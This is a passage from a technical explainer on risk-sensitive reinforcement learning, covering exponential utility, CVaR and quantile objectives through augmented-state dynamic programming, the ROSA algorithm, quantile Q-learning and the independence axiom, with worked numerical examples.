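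In the two-payment example, an agent with exponential utility therefore makes the same choice after a payment of 0 as after a payment of 4. It chooses Risky if λ is below about 0.24 and Safe if λ is above that. But the square-root agent's choice depends on the payment.

Dynamic programming can exploit this property on the original state. Let W(s) be the smallest achievable value of E[e^(−λG)] starting from s, with W equal to 1 at the end of the episode. Then

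W(s) = minₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) e^(−λr) W(s′)

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, give an equivalent equation in logarithmic form and credit it to Howard and Matheson (1972). The rewards enter as factors instead of terms in a sum, so exponential utility avoids the larger state without returning to the expected-reward form. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that no Markov reward on the original state has this utility as its return. A designer who wants a sum of rewards still needs to record C.

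*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) also lists exponential utility as one of a few special cases that need no added state. For tasks of fixed length without discounting, Marthe and colleagues prove that the mean return and exponential utilities are the only objectives, apart from changes of scale and zero point, that dynamic programming on the original state can optimize exactly.

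For expected utilities with a smooth f, a short argument explains why. If the past is irrelevant, adding a constant C to every outcome must leave the ranking of all gambles unchanged. This requires

f(x + C) = a · f(x) + b

where a and b may depend on C but not on x. Differentiating with respect to x shows that moving a distance C along the curve always multiplies its slope by the same factor, a. Only a constant slope or an exponential one behaves this way for every C. A constant slope makes f a straight line, and an exponential slope makes f an exponential.

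Marthe and colleagues also examined methods that track the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only its mean. These methods can exactly optimize only objectives that ordinary dynamic programming can also optimize exactly, because knowing the distribution of future rewards does not replace a record of past rewards. This limit applies only to choosing a policy. For a fixed policy, dynamic programming on the original state can compute, for example, the variance of the return by tracking the mean and the mean square together.

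Discounting makes the agent's behavior depend on time again, but not on the accumulated return. At step t, the remaining rewards are scaled by γᵗ, so the agent acts as if its risk-aversion parameter were λγᵗ instead of λ, and it becomes less risk-averse as the episode goes on.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were recording past reward to handle goals about risk before the reward hypothesis was proposed. Ávila Pires and colleagues note that Kreps outlined a similar statistic for undiscounted problems in 1977. In the 1990s, researchers applied the idea to threshold goals. Defourny and colleagues credit Bouakiz and Kebir (1995) with introducing the threshold probability as an objective, called the "target-level criterion", and observe that the best policies generally must account for the agent's wealth. According to Ma and Yu, Filar and colleagues described threshold and quantile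 goals in 1995 as related problems.

Bäuerle and Ott introduced the discounted stock in 2011 to maximize CVaR. The same year, Keramati and Gutkin arrived at the telescoping reward in a model of how animals regulate hunger and other internal states. Their reward is the reduction in "drive", which measures how far the animal is from its ideal internal state. Ávila Pires and colleagues point out that Theorem 20 gives this reward when f is minus the drive. Their theorem, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in August 2025, extends a result by Bowling and colleagues to the augmented state. It also allows rewards with several components, so an agent can keep separate running totals for, say, food and water.

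## How is CVaR turned into an expected-reward problem?

The telescoping reward works for any goal of the form E[f(G)], but CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, does not have this form. Which outcomes count as the worst depends on the policy, so no single f can pick them out in advance. Instead, a designer sets up an ordinary expected-reward problem for each value of a number η and then searches for the best η.

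### Why one utility function is not enough

In the two-payment example, the best action after the coin pays 4 depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had paid 0. Choosing Risky after a 0 and Safe after a 4 gives a CVaR of 3 at level 1/2, while the other three deterministic policies each give 2. So if the agent planned to choose Safe after a 0, Safe and Risky are equally good after a 4. If it planned to choose Risky after a 0, Safe is better after a 4.

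Expected utility rules this out. For any f,

E[f(G)] = ½ E[f(G) | coin pays 0] + ½ E[f(G) | coin pays 4]

and the agent's plan for a 0 affects only the first term. If Safe beats Risky after a 4 under one plan, it does so by the same amount under the other. No choice of f can therefore reproduce CVaR's ranking of the four policies.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The way around this comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, wanted to choose investment portfolios with low CVaR, and found that they could write CVaR as the answer to a small optimization problem. They measured losses. For returns, the formula is

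CVaR = max over η of { η − E[(η − G)+]/α }

Here (η − G)+ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return G falls below η, or zero if it doesn't. For a fixed η, the expression in braces is a constant plus the expected utility E[f(G)], with f(x) = −(η − x)+/α. This f rises linearly with slope 1/α up to η and is flat above it, so return beyond η adds no utility.

To see which η is best for a given policy, suppose the return varies continuously and raise η by a tiny amount d. The first term grows by d. Each outcome below η now falls short by an extra d, so the penalty grows by d · P(G ≤ η)/α. The slope of the whole expression is therefore

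1 − P(G ≤ η)/α

The objective's derivative with respect to η is positive while less than a fraction α of outcomes lie below η, and negative once more than α do. The objective therefore peaks where P(G ≤ η) = α, so the best η is the α-quantile of the return, its VaR. At this η, the expected amount by which the return falls short of η equals α times the gap between η and the average of the worst α fraction of outcomes. Dividing that amount by α and subtracting the result from η gives this average, which is the CVaR.

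Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 proof assumes a return distribution without jumps, but their follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extends the theory to discrete outcomes. The formula automatically splits the probability of a borderline outcome. For the earlier gamble that pays 11 or 0 with equal chance, at α = 0.8, the best η is 11 and the expected shortfall is 5.5. The formula gives 11 − 5.5/0.8 = 4.125, which matches the integral definition. Discrete returns can also make the slope zero over an interval. For the policy that always chooses Safe, at α = 1/2, every η from 2 to 6 gives the same answer, 2.

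Although the best η is the VaR, maximizing CVaR can lead to a different choice than maximizing VaR. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) compares a certain cost of 0.5 with a gamble that has an even chance of costing 0 or 2. At level 1/2, the certain cost has the better CVaR (0.5 against 2), but the gamble has the better VaR (0 against 0.5).

### Exchanging the two maximizations

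The designer wants the policy with the highest CVaR, which now means maximizing over policies π and, for each policy, over η. The order makes no difference:

max over π of max over η { η − E[(η − G)+]/α } = max over η of { η − (1/α) · min over π of E[(η − G)+] }

Both sides equal the largest value over all pairs of a policy and an η, so the order of the two maximizations doesn't matter. But swapping a maximum with a minimum can change the value. On the right-hand side, the inner problem is an expected-utility problem because η is constant, so we can handle it with the augmented state.

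This is Bäuerle and Ott's method. They minimize discounted costs and call their risk level τ, which corresponds to 1 − α here. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, restate the method for rewards and use it to prove bounds on how fast an agent can learn. In their version the agent carries a budget b, the amount of return it still needs to reach η. The budget is the negative of the stock from the previous section. Without discounting, the steps are:

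1. List candidate values of η between the lowest and highest possible returns. Values outside this range cannot do better.
2. Work backwards to find V(s, b), the smallest achievable expected shortfall from state s with budget b. At the end of the episode, V(s, b) = (b)+, which is b if b is positive and 0 otherwise. Before that, V(s, b) = minₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) V(s′, b − r).
3. For each η, compute η − V(s₀, η)/α, where s₀ is the starting state. Call the η with the highest result η*.
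4. Start the agent in the augmented state (s₀, η*). At each step it takes the action that minimizes the expected shortfall, then subtracts the reward it receives from b.

The starting budget in step 4 is how the result of the outer search reaches the agent. Once the episode begins, α plays no further part. The agent needs only its state and its budget. (Some methods instead have the agent update the risk level as it goes.)

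Each candidate η is a different starting budget, so Step 2 covers every η in a single pass if the table includes every budget. A learning algorithm that handles one η at a time has to solve a new problem for each. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) accordingly describes CVaR control as a family of risk-neutral problems.

To use an ordinary reward-maximizing algorithm for the inner problem, the designer can apply the telescoping formula, which gives a reward of

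(b)+ − (b′)+

where b′ = b − r. When payments are positive, this is the part of the payment that fills the remaining gap. An agent with a budget of 2 that receives 6 earns a new reward of 2, and the surplus of 4 earns nothing.

With discounting, the budget update becomes b′ = (b − r)/γ. Discounting causes none of the trouble for CVaR that it did for threshold goals, because it only multiplies the shortfall by γ. Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore list CVaR among the goals that dynamic programming can optimize even in tasks that never end. Bäuerle and Ott had already proved a version of this for bounded costs. In their proof, stopping the calculation after finitely many steps changes the expected excess cost by at most the largest discounted cost that the remaining steps could add.

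*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) still uses the two-level structure to analyze static risk measures, with an outer parameter and a state that records the accumulated cost.

### The two-payment example at level 1/2

At α = 1/2, the quantity to maximize is η minus twice the expected shortfall. When η = 6 and the coin gives 0, the budget stays at 6. Safe leaves a shortfall of 4, while Risky leaves either 0 or 6, an average of 3, so Risky is better. When the coin gives 4 instead, the budget falls to 2. Safe leaves no shortfall, while Risky leaves an average shortfall of 1, so Safe is better. The expected shortfall is ½ · 3 + ½ · 0 = 1.5, and the outer value is 6 − 2 · 1.5 = 3.

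Repeating this for other values of η gives:

| η | Best action after 0 | Best action after 4 | Expected shortfall | Outer value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | either | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Safe | either | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Safe | either | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | either | either | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Risky | Safe | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 6 | Risky | Safe | 1.5 | 3 |
| 8 | Risky | either | 3.5 | 1 |
| 10 | Risky | Risky | 5 | 0 |

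The outer value rises to 2 at η = 2, stays flat until η = 4, rises to 3 at η = 6, and then falls. The best policy is therefore to choose Risky after 0 and Safe after 4. Its CVaR is 3, compared with 2 for every Markov policy on the original state. Its VaR at level 1/2 is 6, equal to the best η.

With a low η, the agent learns only to avoid the very worst returns. When η is at least 10, no return exceeds it, so minimizing the expected shortfall is the same as maximizing the mean, and the agent always chooses Risky. The outer search rejects such high values because the penalty grows faster than the first term, η.

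The outer value at a particular η can be lower than the CVaR of the corresponding policy but never higher, because a policy's CVaR is the maximum over all η. For example, at η = 5 the value is 2.5, but the policy is already the best one, with a CVaR of 3. Even a rough search over η therefore gives a lower bound on the CVaR of the policy it finds.

If η were set to 6 in advance, maximizing a single expected utility would find the best policy, but it would not reproduce CVaR's ranking of the other policies. At η = 6, always choosing Safe scores 2, while choosing Safe after 0 and Risky after 4 scores 1, although both policies have a CVaR of 2.

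### The outer search can get stuck

The flat stretch between 2 and 4 is a problem for any method that improves η by small steps. A search that starts at η = 1 would climb to 2 and stop there, because the value doesn't rise again until η passes 4. The resulting CVaR would be 2, no better than that of a policy that ignores the coin.

For any single policy, the expression in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is concave in η, so any local maximum is also global. But the best policy changes with η. The outer value follows the curve for the policy "Safe after 0" up to η = 4 and the curve for "Risky after 0" beyond it. The maximum of several concave curves need not be concave, so the outer value can have a local maximum that isn't global.

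Rockafellar and Uryasev did not face this difficulty with portfolios. An investor who puts half the money in each of two portfolios gets the average of their losses in every scenario. This makes the joint problem in the portfolio and η convex, so a local search finds the global optimum, and with a finite sample of scenarios the problem reduces to linear programming. Mixing two policies does not average their outcomes in this way, because an agent that tosses a coin between Safe and Risky gets the payment from only one of them.

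Bäuerle and Ott found the same lack of convexity in a casino game. A gambler starts with 5 units, plays five games with an 80% chance of winning each, and can bet any whole amount up to the current capital. Betting everything each time maximizes the mean and ends with either 160 units or nothing. That policy is still optimal for CVaR at a level of about 0.88, but at a level of 0.025 the best policy is never to bet. At a level of about 0.51, the best policy averaged 12.3 units over its worst 51% of outcomes in 100,000 simulated runs, while betting everything averaged 0 over the same fraction.

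They call the computation "quite hard", but they also prove that the slope of the outer value, in the notation used here, is never steeper than 1 + 1/α, and they suggest a bisection procedure that uses this limit. Ordinary bisection could still miss the maximum, but a fine enough grid gets close to it. At α = 0.05 the limit is 21, so a grid with a spacing of 0.01 comes within about 0.1 of the best possible value, provided the inner problem is solved exactly. Since η is a single number, such a grid is practical when a planner can tabulate the inner problem, but much less so when each inner problem requires training a neural network.

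### Using any risk-neutral learner

A cheaper approach is to adjust the policy and η in turn. Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization*, built an algorithm called ROSA that does this around any standard reinforcement-learning method. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent collects a batch of trajectories with its current policy.
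2. ROSA estimates the best η for that policy. For CVaR this is a quantile of the returns in the batch.
3. ROSA rewrites the trajectories. It adds the accumulated return and the current discount weight to every state, sets all the rewards to zero except the last, and makes the last one a function of the return and η.
4. The standard method updates the policy from the rewritten trajectories, as it would from any others.

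None of this requires the environment's transition probabilities, and the learner in step 4 never needs to know that the goal concerns risk.

The same procedure covers other goals once they have the form "maximize over η and π the expected value of some function of G and η, plus a term that depends only on η". An ordinary expected utility fits without any η. The mean-variance objective, E[G] − λ Var(G), fits because

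(E[G])² = max over η of { 2ηE[G] − η² }

Substituting this into the variance leaves an inner problem with the utility (1 + 2λη)G − λG² and an outer term −λη². For a given policy, the best η is its mean return. The inner utility is an upside-down parabola that peaks at η + 1/(2λ), so a mean-variance agent aims for a target above its average return. Its utility falls when the return exceeds that target, whereas a CVaR agent is indifferent to overshooting.

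Bisi and colleagues claim convergence only to a local optimum, and say the initial policy probably affects which one. In the two-payment example, suppose the agent begins by always choosing Safe, and the algorithm sets η to the smallest 1/2-quantile of its returns, which is 2. At η = 2, Safe after 0 is the only way to avoid a shortfall, so the agent keeps choosing it, and the quantile stays at 2 whatever the agent does after 4. The alternation therefore never reaches the policy with a CVaR of 3. If the algorithm had picked η = 6, which is equally good for the initial policy, the next update would have found the best policy.

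The augmented state still has an advantage over earlier methods that adjusted a policy that depends only on the original state to raise CVaR. One of these methods, by Tamar and colleagues, is equivalent to ROSA with a simple learner but without the added variables. In the two-payment example, such a method could never do better than 2, even with perfect optimization.

Bisi and colleagues tested ROSA with four standard learning algorithms. In the simplest test, the agent picks a single number a between −1 and 1 and receives a normally distributed reward whose mean and standard deviation are both 1 − |a|. The CVaR is proportional to 1 − |a|, and the constant of proportionality becomes negative when α drops below about 0.38, so the best choice switches from a = 0 to a = ±1. ROSA came very close to the best achievable CVaR with all four algorithms. This is good evidence that the search for η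 works, but it doesn't test the use of the accumulated return, which the agent never needs because each episode has only one decision.

The harder tests have no known optimum for comparison. On a trading task built from daily values of the S&P stock index, ROSA learned faster and more steadily than specialized methods for CVaR and mean-variance when all were trained on 15 million samples. It also improved all the risk objectives on two simulated walking robots whose motors became noisier as they pushed harder, where the specialized methods performed very poorly. CVaR was the hardest objective there, and both algorithms tested on one robot struggled at the more cautious setting. These results support the claim that a risk-neutral learner can handle transformed data in large problems, but they don't establish that it finds the best CVaR policy.

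### Spectral risk measures

CVaR gives equal weight to every outcome in the worst fraction α and no weight to the rest. A spectral risk measure replaces this sharp cut-off with a weight φ(u) for each quantile:

∫₀¹ VaR(u) φ(u) du

The weights integrate to 1 and never increase with u, so a worse outcome gets at least as much weight as a better one. Every such measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. For example, an equal mix of the mean and CVaR at level 0.2 gives every outcome some weight and the worst fifth extra weight.

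In the two-payment example, let the objective be (1 − w) times the mean plus w times CVaR at level 1/2. Always choosing Risky scores 5(1 − w) + 2w. Choosing Risky after 0 and Safe after 4 scores 4.5(1 − w) + 3w, which is higher when w is more than 1/3.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula extends to these mixtures by giving each CVaR its own η. With levels α₁, …, αₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ, the objective becomes the maximum over η₁, …, ηₙ of

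Σ wᵢηᵢ + E[h(G)], where h(x) = −Σ (wᵢ/αᵢ)(ηᵢ − x)+

The function h is concave, with a kink at each ηᵢ. For fixed η values, the objective is again a constant plus an expected utility, so the inner problem needs only the accumulated return and the discount weight as extra state variables. The outer search is harder because it now covers n numbers, or a whole function h if φ varies continuously.

Bäuerle and Glauner extended the augmented-state method to spectral measures in 2021. According to *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025), they approximate the unknown function h with straight segments and solve the outer problem with a general-purpose global optimizer. *Beyond CVaR* avoids that optimizer by alternating between updating h and updating the policy, much as ROSA does. Its agent learns the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average, which provides the quantiles for the starting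 state. Those quantiles give the best h for the current policy in closed form. The agent then finds the best policy for that h, and the cycle repeats.

Moghimi and Ku prove that the objective never falls from one cycle to the next, but the result is only a lower bound on the best achievable value. The guarantee for plain CVaR is stronger because the budget combines η with the past rewards in one number, so a table of budgets covers every possible η. With many η values, the state would have to include all of them to get the same coverage, which they reject as impractical.

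The wider choice of objectives may still help in practice. In a simulated lunar landing with random wind, Moghimi and Ku trained some agents on CVaR at level 0.2 and others on an equal mix of that CVaR and the mean. The mixed objective gave a higher average return (31.7 against 22.3) and a better CVaR at level 0.2 (−2.9 against −13.5), even though the other agents had trained on that CVaR alone. The CVaR scores varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of about 21 and 15, so the difference may be partly luck. Moghimi and Ku argue that agents trained only on CVaR do worse because they learn nothing from their good outcomes.

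## How are quantile goals handled, and can the agent track a risk level instead?

A designer can optimize a quantile by solving a series of ordinary expected-reward problems, even though a quantile, like CVaR, is not an average of one fixed function of the return. Each problem fixes a target v and maximizes the probability that the return reaches it, which the telescoping reward already handles. Some researchers have tried replacing the accumulated return in the agent's state with a remaining risk level. This works for quantiles, but the corresponding method for CVaR can choose the wrong policy.

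### Searching over targets

Write p*(v) for the best achievable probability of a return of at least v. Some policy has a quantile of at least v exactly when some policy reaches v with probability at least 1 − τ. Therefore

best q(τ) = the largest v such that p*(v) ≥ 1 − τ

Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016) prove this in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* and find the best v by bisection. Every run that reaches a high target also reaches all lower ones, so p*(v) never rises as v rises, and this makes bisection work. If p*(v) is large enough, the answer is v or higher, and otherwise it is lower. Twenty tests narrow a range of 0 to 1,000 to about 0.001. The search over η for CVaR has no such guarantee.

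In the two-payment example, the best probabilities are:

| Target v | Best action after 0 | Best action after 4 | p*(v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Safe | either | 1 |
| 4 | Risky | either | 3/4 |
| 6 | Risky | Safe | 3/4 |
| 10 | either | Risky | 1/4 |

At τ = 1/4, the agent must reach the target return with probability at least 3/4. The highest target it can reach that often is 6, so the best quantile is 6. Markov policies on the original state achieve at most 4. As with CVaR, solving the final inner problem finds the best policy but doesn't necessarily rank the other policies by their quantiles. For example, always choosing Safe and always choosing Risky both reach 6 half the time, so the inner problem scores them equally, but their quantiles at τ = 1/4 are 2 and 4, respectively.

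Gilbert and colleagues prove that, for tasks of fixed length, some optimal policy is deterministic and needs only the time step, the current state and the accumulated return. They also point out that quantiles require only a ranking of outcomes, so a designer can sort episodes into "bad", "good" and "excellent" without deciding how much better one is than another.

The choice between the two definitions of a quantile can change which policy is best. In an example adapted from one of theirs, one policy pays 1 or 3 with equal chance, and another pays 2 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. The first policy has the higher q(0.5), 3 against 2, but the second has the higher VaR at level 0.5, 2 against 1. The search for the best VaR therefore needs a slightly different test, with strict inequalities.

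A quantile objective can also encourage gambling if τ is high. In another of their examples, an agent can take a sure payment of 1 and finish, or gamble. With probability 0.1, the gamble pays 1 and lets the agent choose again; otherwise it pays −1 and ends the task. With a discount of 0.9 and τ = 0.95, the quantile is 0.1 for always gambling, 1 for taking the sure payment immediately, and 1.9 for gambling once and then taking the sure payment, although this last policy loses 1 nine times out of ten.

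### Learning the target from experience

Bisection requires solving each inner problem before starting the next, but an agent that learns by trial and error never fully solves the first one. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and Weng, 2016) therefore adjusts the target while the agent learns. It uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience.

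The algorithm numbers the possible final outcomes from worst to best and sets a target θ on that scale. An outcome at or above θ earns a reward of 1, one at least a full step below earns 0, and the reward rises linearly in between. If the estimated chance of success is below 1 − τ, the algorithm lowers θ slightly, and otherwise it raises θ. These adjustments shrink faster than the Q-learning updates, so θ is eventually almost fixed relative to them. The total return must be identifiable from the final outcome, which for most tasks means recording the accumulated return in the state.

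The agent still achieves the best quantile despite the sloping part of the reward. Suppose θ settles between outcomes k and k + 1, where k is the best achievable quantile. The expected reward equals 1 − τ and is a weighted average of the chances of reaching k and k + 1. The chance of reaching k + 1 is below 1 − τ, so the chance of reaching k must be at least 1 − τ.

Gilbert and Weng tested the algorithm on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, with 15 questions and three lifelines. They trained for 1 million steps in one run and 10 million in another. With τ = 0.3, the estimated chance of success approached the required 0.7 in shrinking oscillations, and θ settled near the fourth outcome. These results are encouraging for a small problem, but they do not prove that the algorithm converges.

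### Tracking the remaining risk

After the coin pays 0 in the two-payment example, the best plan is to choose Risky. An agent that forgot the plan and maximized q(1/4) again from that point would choose Safe, because Safe guarantees 2 and Risky pays nothing half the time. Gilbert and colleagues deal with this inconsistency by having the agent stick to its original plan. But Risky maximizes a different quantile, q(1/2), so the agent could instead change τ as it goes.

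Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, developed this approach. Their augmented state is (s, τ), where τ is the probability of failure that the agent can still tolerate. Before each step, the agent divides its allowance among the possible next states. If action a leads to state sᵢ with probability pᵢ, and the agent assigns it an allowance qᵢ, the recursion is

V(s, τ) = maxₐ max over q of minᵢ [ rᵢ + V(sᵢ, qᵢ) ], subject to Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ τ

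where rᵢ is the reward on the way to sᵢ. The overall guarantee is the lowest of the guarantees in the separate branches, because every branch must reach the target as often as its allowance requires. An allowance of 1 writes a branch off completely, so the minimum leaves that branch out.

In the basic version the next state determines the reward, so for the two-payment example the two results of the coin count as separate branches. With τ = 1/4, the allowances after 0 and after 4 can average at most 1/4. Three ways of dividing them are:

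| Allowance after 0 | Allowance after 4 | Guarantee after 0 | Guarantee after 4 | Overall guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The last division is the best. It allows the agent to fail half the time after a payment of 0, so the agent chooses Risky there, but allows no failures after a payment of 4, so the agent then chooses Safe. Keeping the level at 1/4 for both steps, as a nested quantile objective does, would make the agent choose Safe every time and guarantee only 2.

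Li and colleagues find the best division by starting every allowance at zero and repeatedly raising the allowance for the branch with the lowest guarantee. A single backward pass computes the best return for every τ. It must cover every τ because the best action now may depend on the quantiles at any level at the next step.

They applied the method to a model of when women with HIV should begin antiretroviral therapy, which strengthens the immune system but may raise the risk of heart disease. The return was a patient's lifetime total of quality-adjusted life years. For a 60-year-old with a CD4 count (a measure of immune strength) of 200, the best action was to wait under a cautious objective and to start treatment under a less cautious one. The recommendations were unstable near the points where the best action changed. For a simulated 20-year-old, the gain over maximizing the mean was larger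 at high quantiles, so the method mattered more for patients willing to take risks.

### Quantile Q-learning

Li and colleagues' recursion requires known transition probabilities, because the cost of an allowance depends on how likely its branch is. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, found a version that an agent can learn from samples. If Q(s, τ, a) is the best achievable quantile after taking action a in state s, then

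Q(s, τ, a) = the τ-quantile of [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, u, a′) ]

where s′ is the random next state and u is a random level drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

For the two-payment example, the best quantile of the second payment is 2 when u is below 1/2 and 6 when u is above 1/2. Adding the coin's payment gives 2, 6, 6 or 10, each with probability 1/4. The 1/4-quantile of this list is 6, as before. No policy produces this distribution, since its mean is 6 and the highest achievable mean is 5. The distribution combines the best results for different targets. A draw from it is at least 6 with probability 3/4, which equals p*(6), and at least 10 with probability 1/4, which equals p*(10).

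When the agent acts, it subtracts each reward from the return it is aiming for and looks up the lowest risk level at which it can get the rest from the next state. An agent aiming for 6 still needs 6 after a reward of 0, which requires a level of 1/2, so it chooses Risky. After a reward of 4, it needs only 2, which it can get at level 0 by choosing Safe. The amount still needed equals the budget in the CVaR method, so the risk level also depends on past rewards, even though the state no longer includes them.

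To learn Q, the agent compares its estimate with sampled values of the expression in brackets. In the simplest version, it raises the estimate by a step proportional to τ when the sample is higher, and lowers it by a step proportional to 1 − τ when the sample is lower. These steps balance when a fraction τ of the samples are below the estimate. With discrete returns, a range of estimates can satisfy that balance, so the algorithm might drift among them. Hau and colleagues smooth the steps so that only one solution remains. They prove that the algorithm converges to it if the step sizes are suitable and the agent gets enough experience of every combination of time, state, level and action.

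That solution is for the smoothed problem on a grid of risk levels, not the exact quantile problem. Without the smoothing, rounding levels down gives a lower bound that the resulting policy is guaranteed to achieve, and rounding up gives an upper bound.

On seven small test problems with τ = 0.25, their policies beat the alternatives on five and tied for best on two. The gain was large in a gambling problem (4.78 against 3.14 for the best alternative) but small in a cliff-walking problem (−9.11 against −9.20). These scores come from policies built with a fine grid of 4,096 levels. In a separate test with 256 levels, the Q-learning estimates approached those from dynamic programming, and the resulting policies performed similarly.

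### The same idea for CVaR

Risk levels also attracted researchers working on CVaR, because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the accumulated return has no natural limits. Their method starts from the dual form of CVaR, which expresses CVaR at level α as the lowest average return that can result from changing the probabilities of outcomes, if no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely.

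Pflug and Pichler showed how to do this calculation one step at a time. For a fixed policy,

CVaR(G) at level α = min over ζ of Σ ζᵢ · [ CVaR(G | sᵢ) at level αζᵢ/pᵢ ]

The weights ζᵢ are the changed probabilities of the next states. They add up to 1, and none may exceed pᵢ/α. A state with more weight also gets a higher risk level, so its CVaR covers more of its outcomes.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) turned this formula into a planning algorithm that chooses the best action separately for each state and risk level. Several later papers adopted the algorithm, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) then showed that the algorithm can fail no matter how finely the planner divides the risk levels.

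In their counterexample, the agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In B it receives 10. In A it can take 0 or choose a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. At α = 1/2, taking 0 gives a CVaR of 0, because the worst half of the outcomes are all zeros. Gambling gives −14, because the worst half consists of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0.

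The planning algorithm gives 4. In this example the weight on A can be anything from 0 to 1, and it equals the risk level that the agent has in A. The weighted sum in the formula comes out as follows:

| Weight on A | Taking 0 in A | Gambling in A | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Lowest over all weights | 0 | −14 | 4 |

A planner finds the true optimum, 0, by taking the minimum for each policy and then picking the better policy. The algorithm instead picks the better action at each weight and then takes the minimum. This assumes that the agent takes 0 when the weight on A is low and gambles when it is high. But the weights are only used to calculate CVaR, and a real agent in A must choose one action. Taking the maximum before the minimum can never give too low a value, so any error makes the plan look safer than it is.

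The error can also affect what the agent does. An agent that follows the algorithm arrives in A with a risk level of 0.6, and at that level the two actions tie. If the agent gambles, its real CVaR is −14, although the algorithm gives 4.

Godbout and Durand call this difference the CVaR evaluation gap. Here it is 18 if the agent gambles at the tie and 4 if it takes 0. They trace the failure to policies whose actions depend on the risk level. When the minimization changes the weights, it changes the risk levels and therefore the actions, so the calculation no longer describes one fixed way of behaving. They prove that the calculated value is never below the policy's real CVaR.

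The method sometimes works. In the two-payment example at α = 1/2, it correctly gives 3. Hau and colleagues suggest that researchers missed the problem because the formula is right for any policy whose actions don't depend on the weights. Their result doesn't affect methods that record the accumulated return, because those involve two maximizations, whose order doesn't matter.

### Why the quantile version survives

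The quantile recursion is safe for the same reason. The agent chooses both its allowances and its policy to maximize the guarantee. The recursion also takes a minimum over next states, but the action in one branch doesn't affect the guarantee in another, so each branch can be optimized separately.

Hau and colleagues' 2023 paper corrects a detail in Li and colleagues' version, which uses the lower of the two definitions of a quantile. With that definition, the allowances must average strictly less than τ. Otherwise, for a fair coin flip with a reward of 0 or 1 and τ = 1/2, the agent could use its whole allowance to ignore the 0 and report a quantile of 1, although the lower quantile is 0. Li and colleagues also extended their method to an objective they call CVaR, but for rewards their formula averages the best outcomes instead of the worst, so it doesn't provide a cautious alternative.

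Godbout and Durand prove that in some environments, no single policy trained on states and risk levels is optimal at every starting risk level. Repairing the CVaR algorithm would therefore not always give users what they hoped for, which was one policy they could train once and use at any starting level. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level.

Recording the accumulated return avoids this limit, because one policy can serve every starting budget. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) uses this to learn policies for all risk levels in a single run, with an error that depends on how finely it divides the budget.

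## Which goals stay out of reach, and does the reduction answer the critics?

To be expressed as expected reward, threshold probabilities and curved utilities need only a state that records the accumulated return. CVaR and quantiles also need an outer search that solves the expected-reward problem repeatedly, because they violate the independence axiom, a condition on preferences. No single reward can reproduce the policy ranking of a goal that violates this axiom, whatever the state records, but an agent can often still find the best policy.

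### The independence axiom

The independence axiom concerns choices between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose someone prefers lottery A to lottery B, and must now choose between them before a coin is flipped. They receive the lottery they chose if the coin lands tails, and a third lottery, C, if it lands heads. The axiom requires them to choose A again, whatever C is and however biased the coin.

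John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that preferences over lotteries satisfy independence and three milder axioms exactly when they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The first two milder axioms require that every pair of lotteries be comparable and that preferences be transitive. The third, continuity, requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C be exactly as good as B.

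Every expected total reward obeys independence. The average over a mixture is the weighted average of the separate averages, so C adds the same amount to both options. CVaR breaks the axiom, as Ávila Pires and colleagues show with a small example at α = 1/2:

| Lottery | Outcomes | CVaR at level 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 for certain | 0 |
| B | −1 or 2, with equal chance | −1 |
| A mixed equally with a sure 2 | 0 or 2, with equal chance | 0 |
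| B mixed equally with a sure 2 | −1 with probability 1/4; 2 with probability 3/4 | 0.5 |

A is better on its own, but B is better in the mixture. On its own, B's outcome of −1 fills the entire worst half. In the mixture, it fills only half of the worst half, and outcomes of 2 fill the rest. As in the two-payment example, how much a bad outcome counts depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. An agent cannot get this information from its accumulated return, or even from a complete memory of the current run.

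One response is that such a goal is defective. Bowling and colleagues derive a weaker condition from independence, called sequential consistency, which says that the best way to continue after some history should not depend on histories that didn't happen. They think this condition is much harder to reject than independence. CVaR violates it too, since the agent in the example prefers B on tails before the toss but prefers A once tails has come up.

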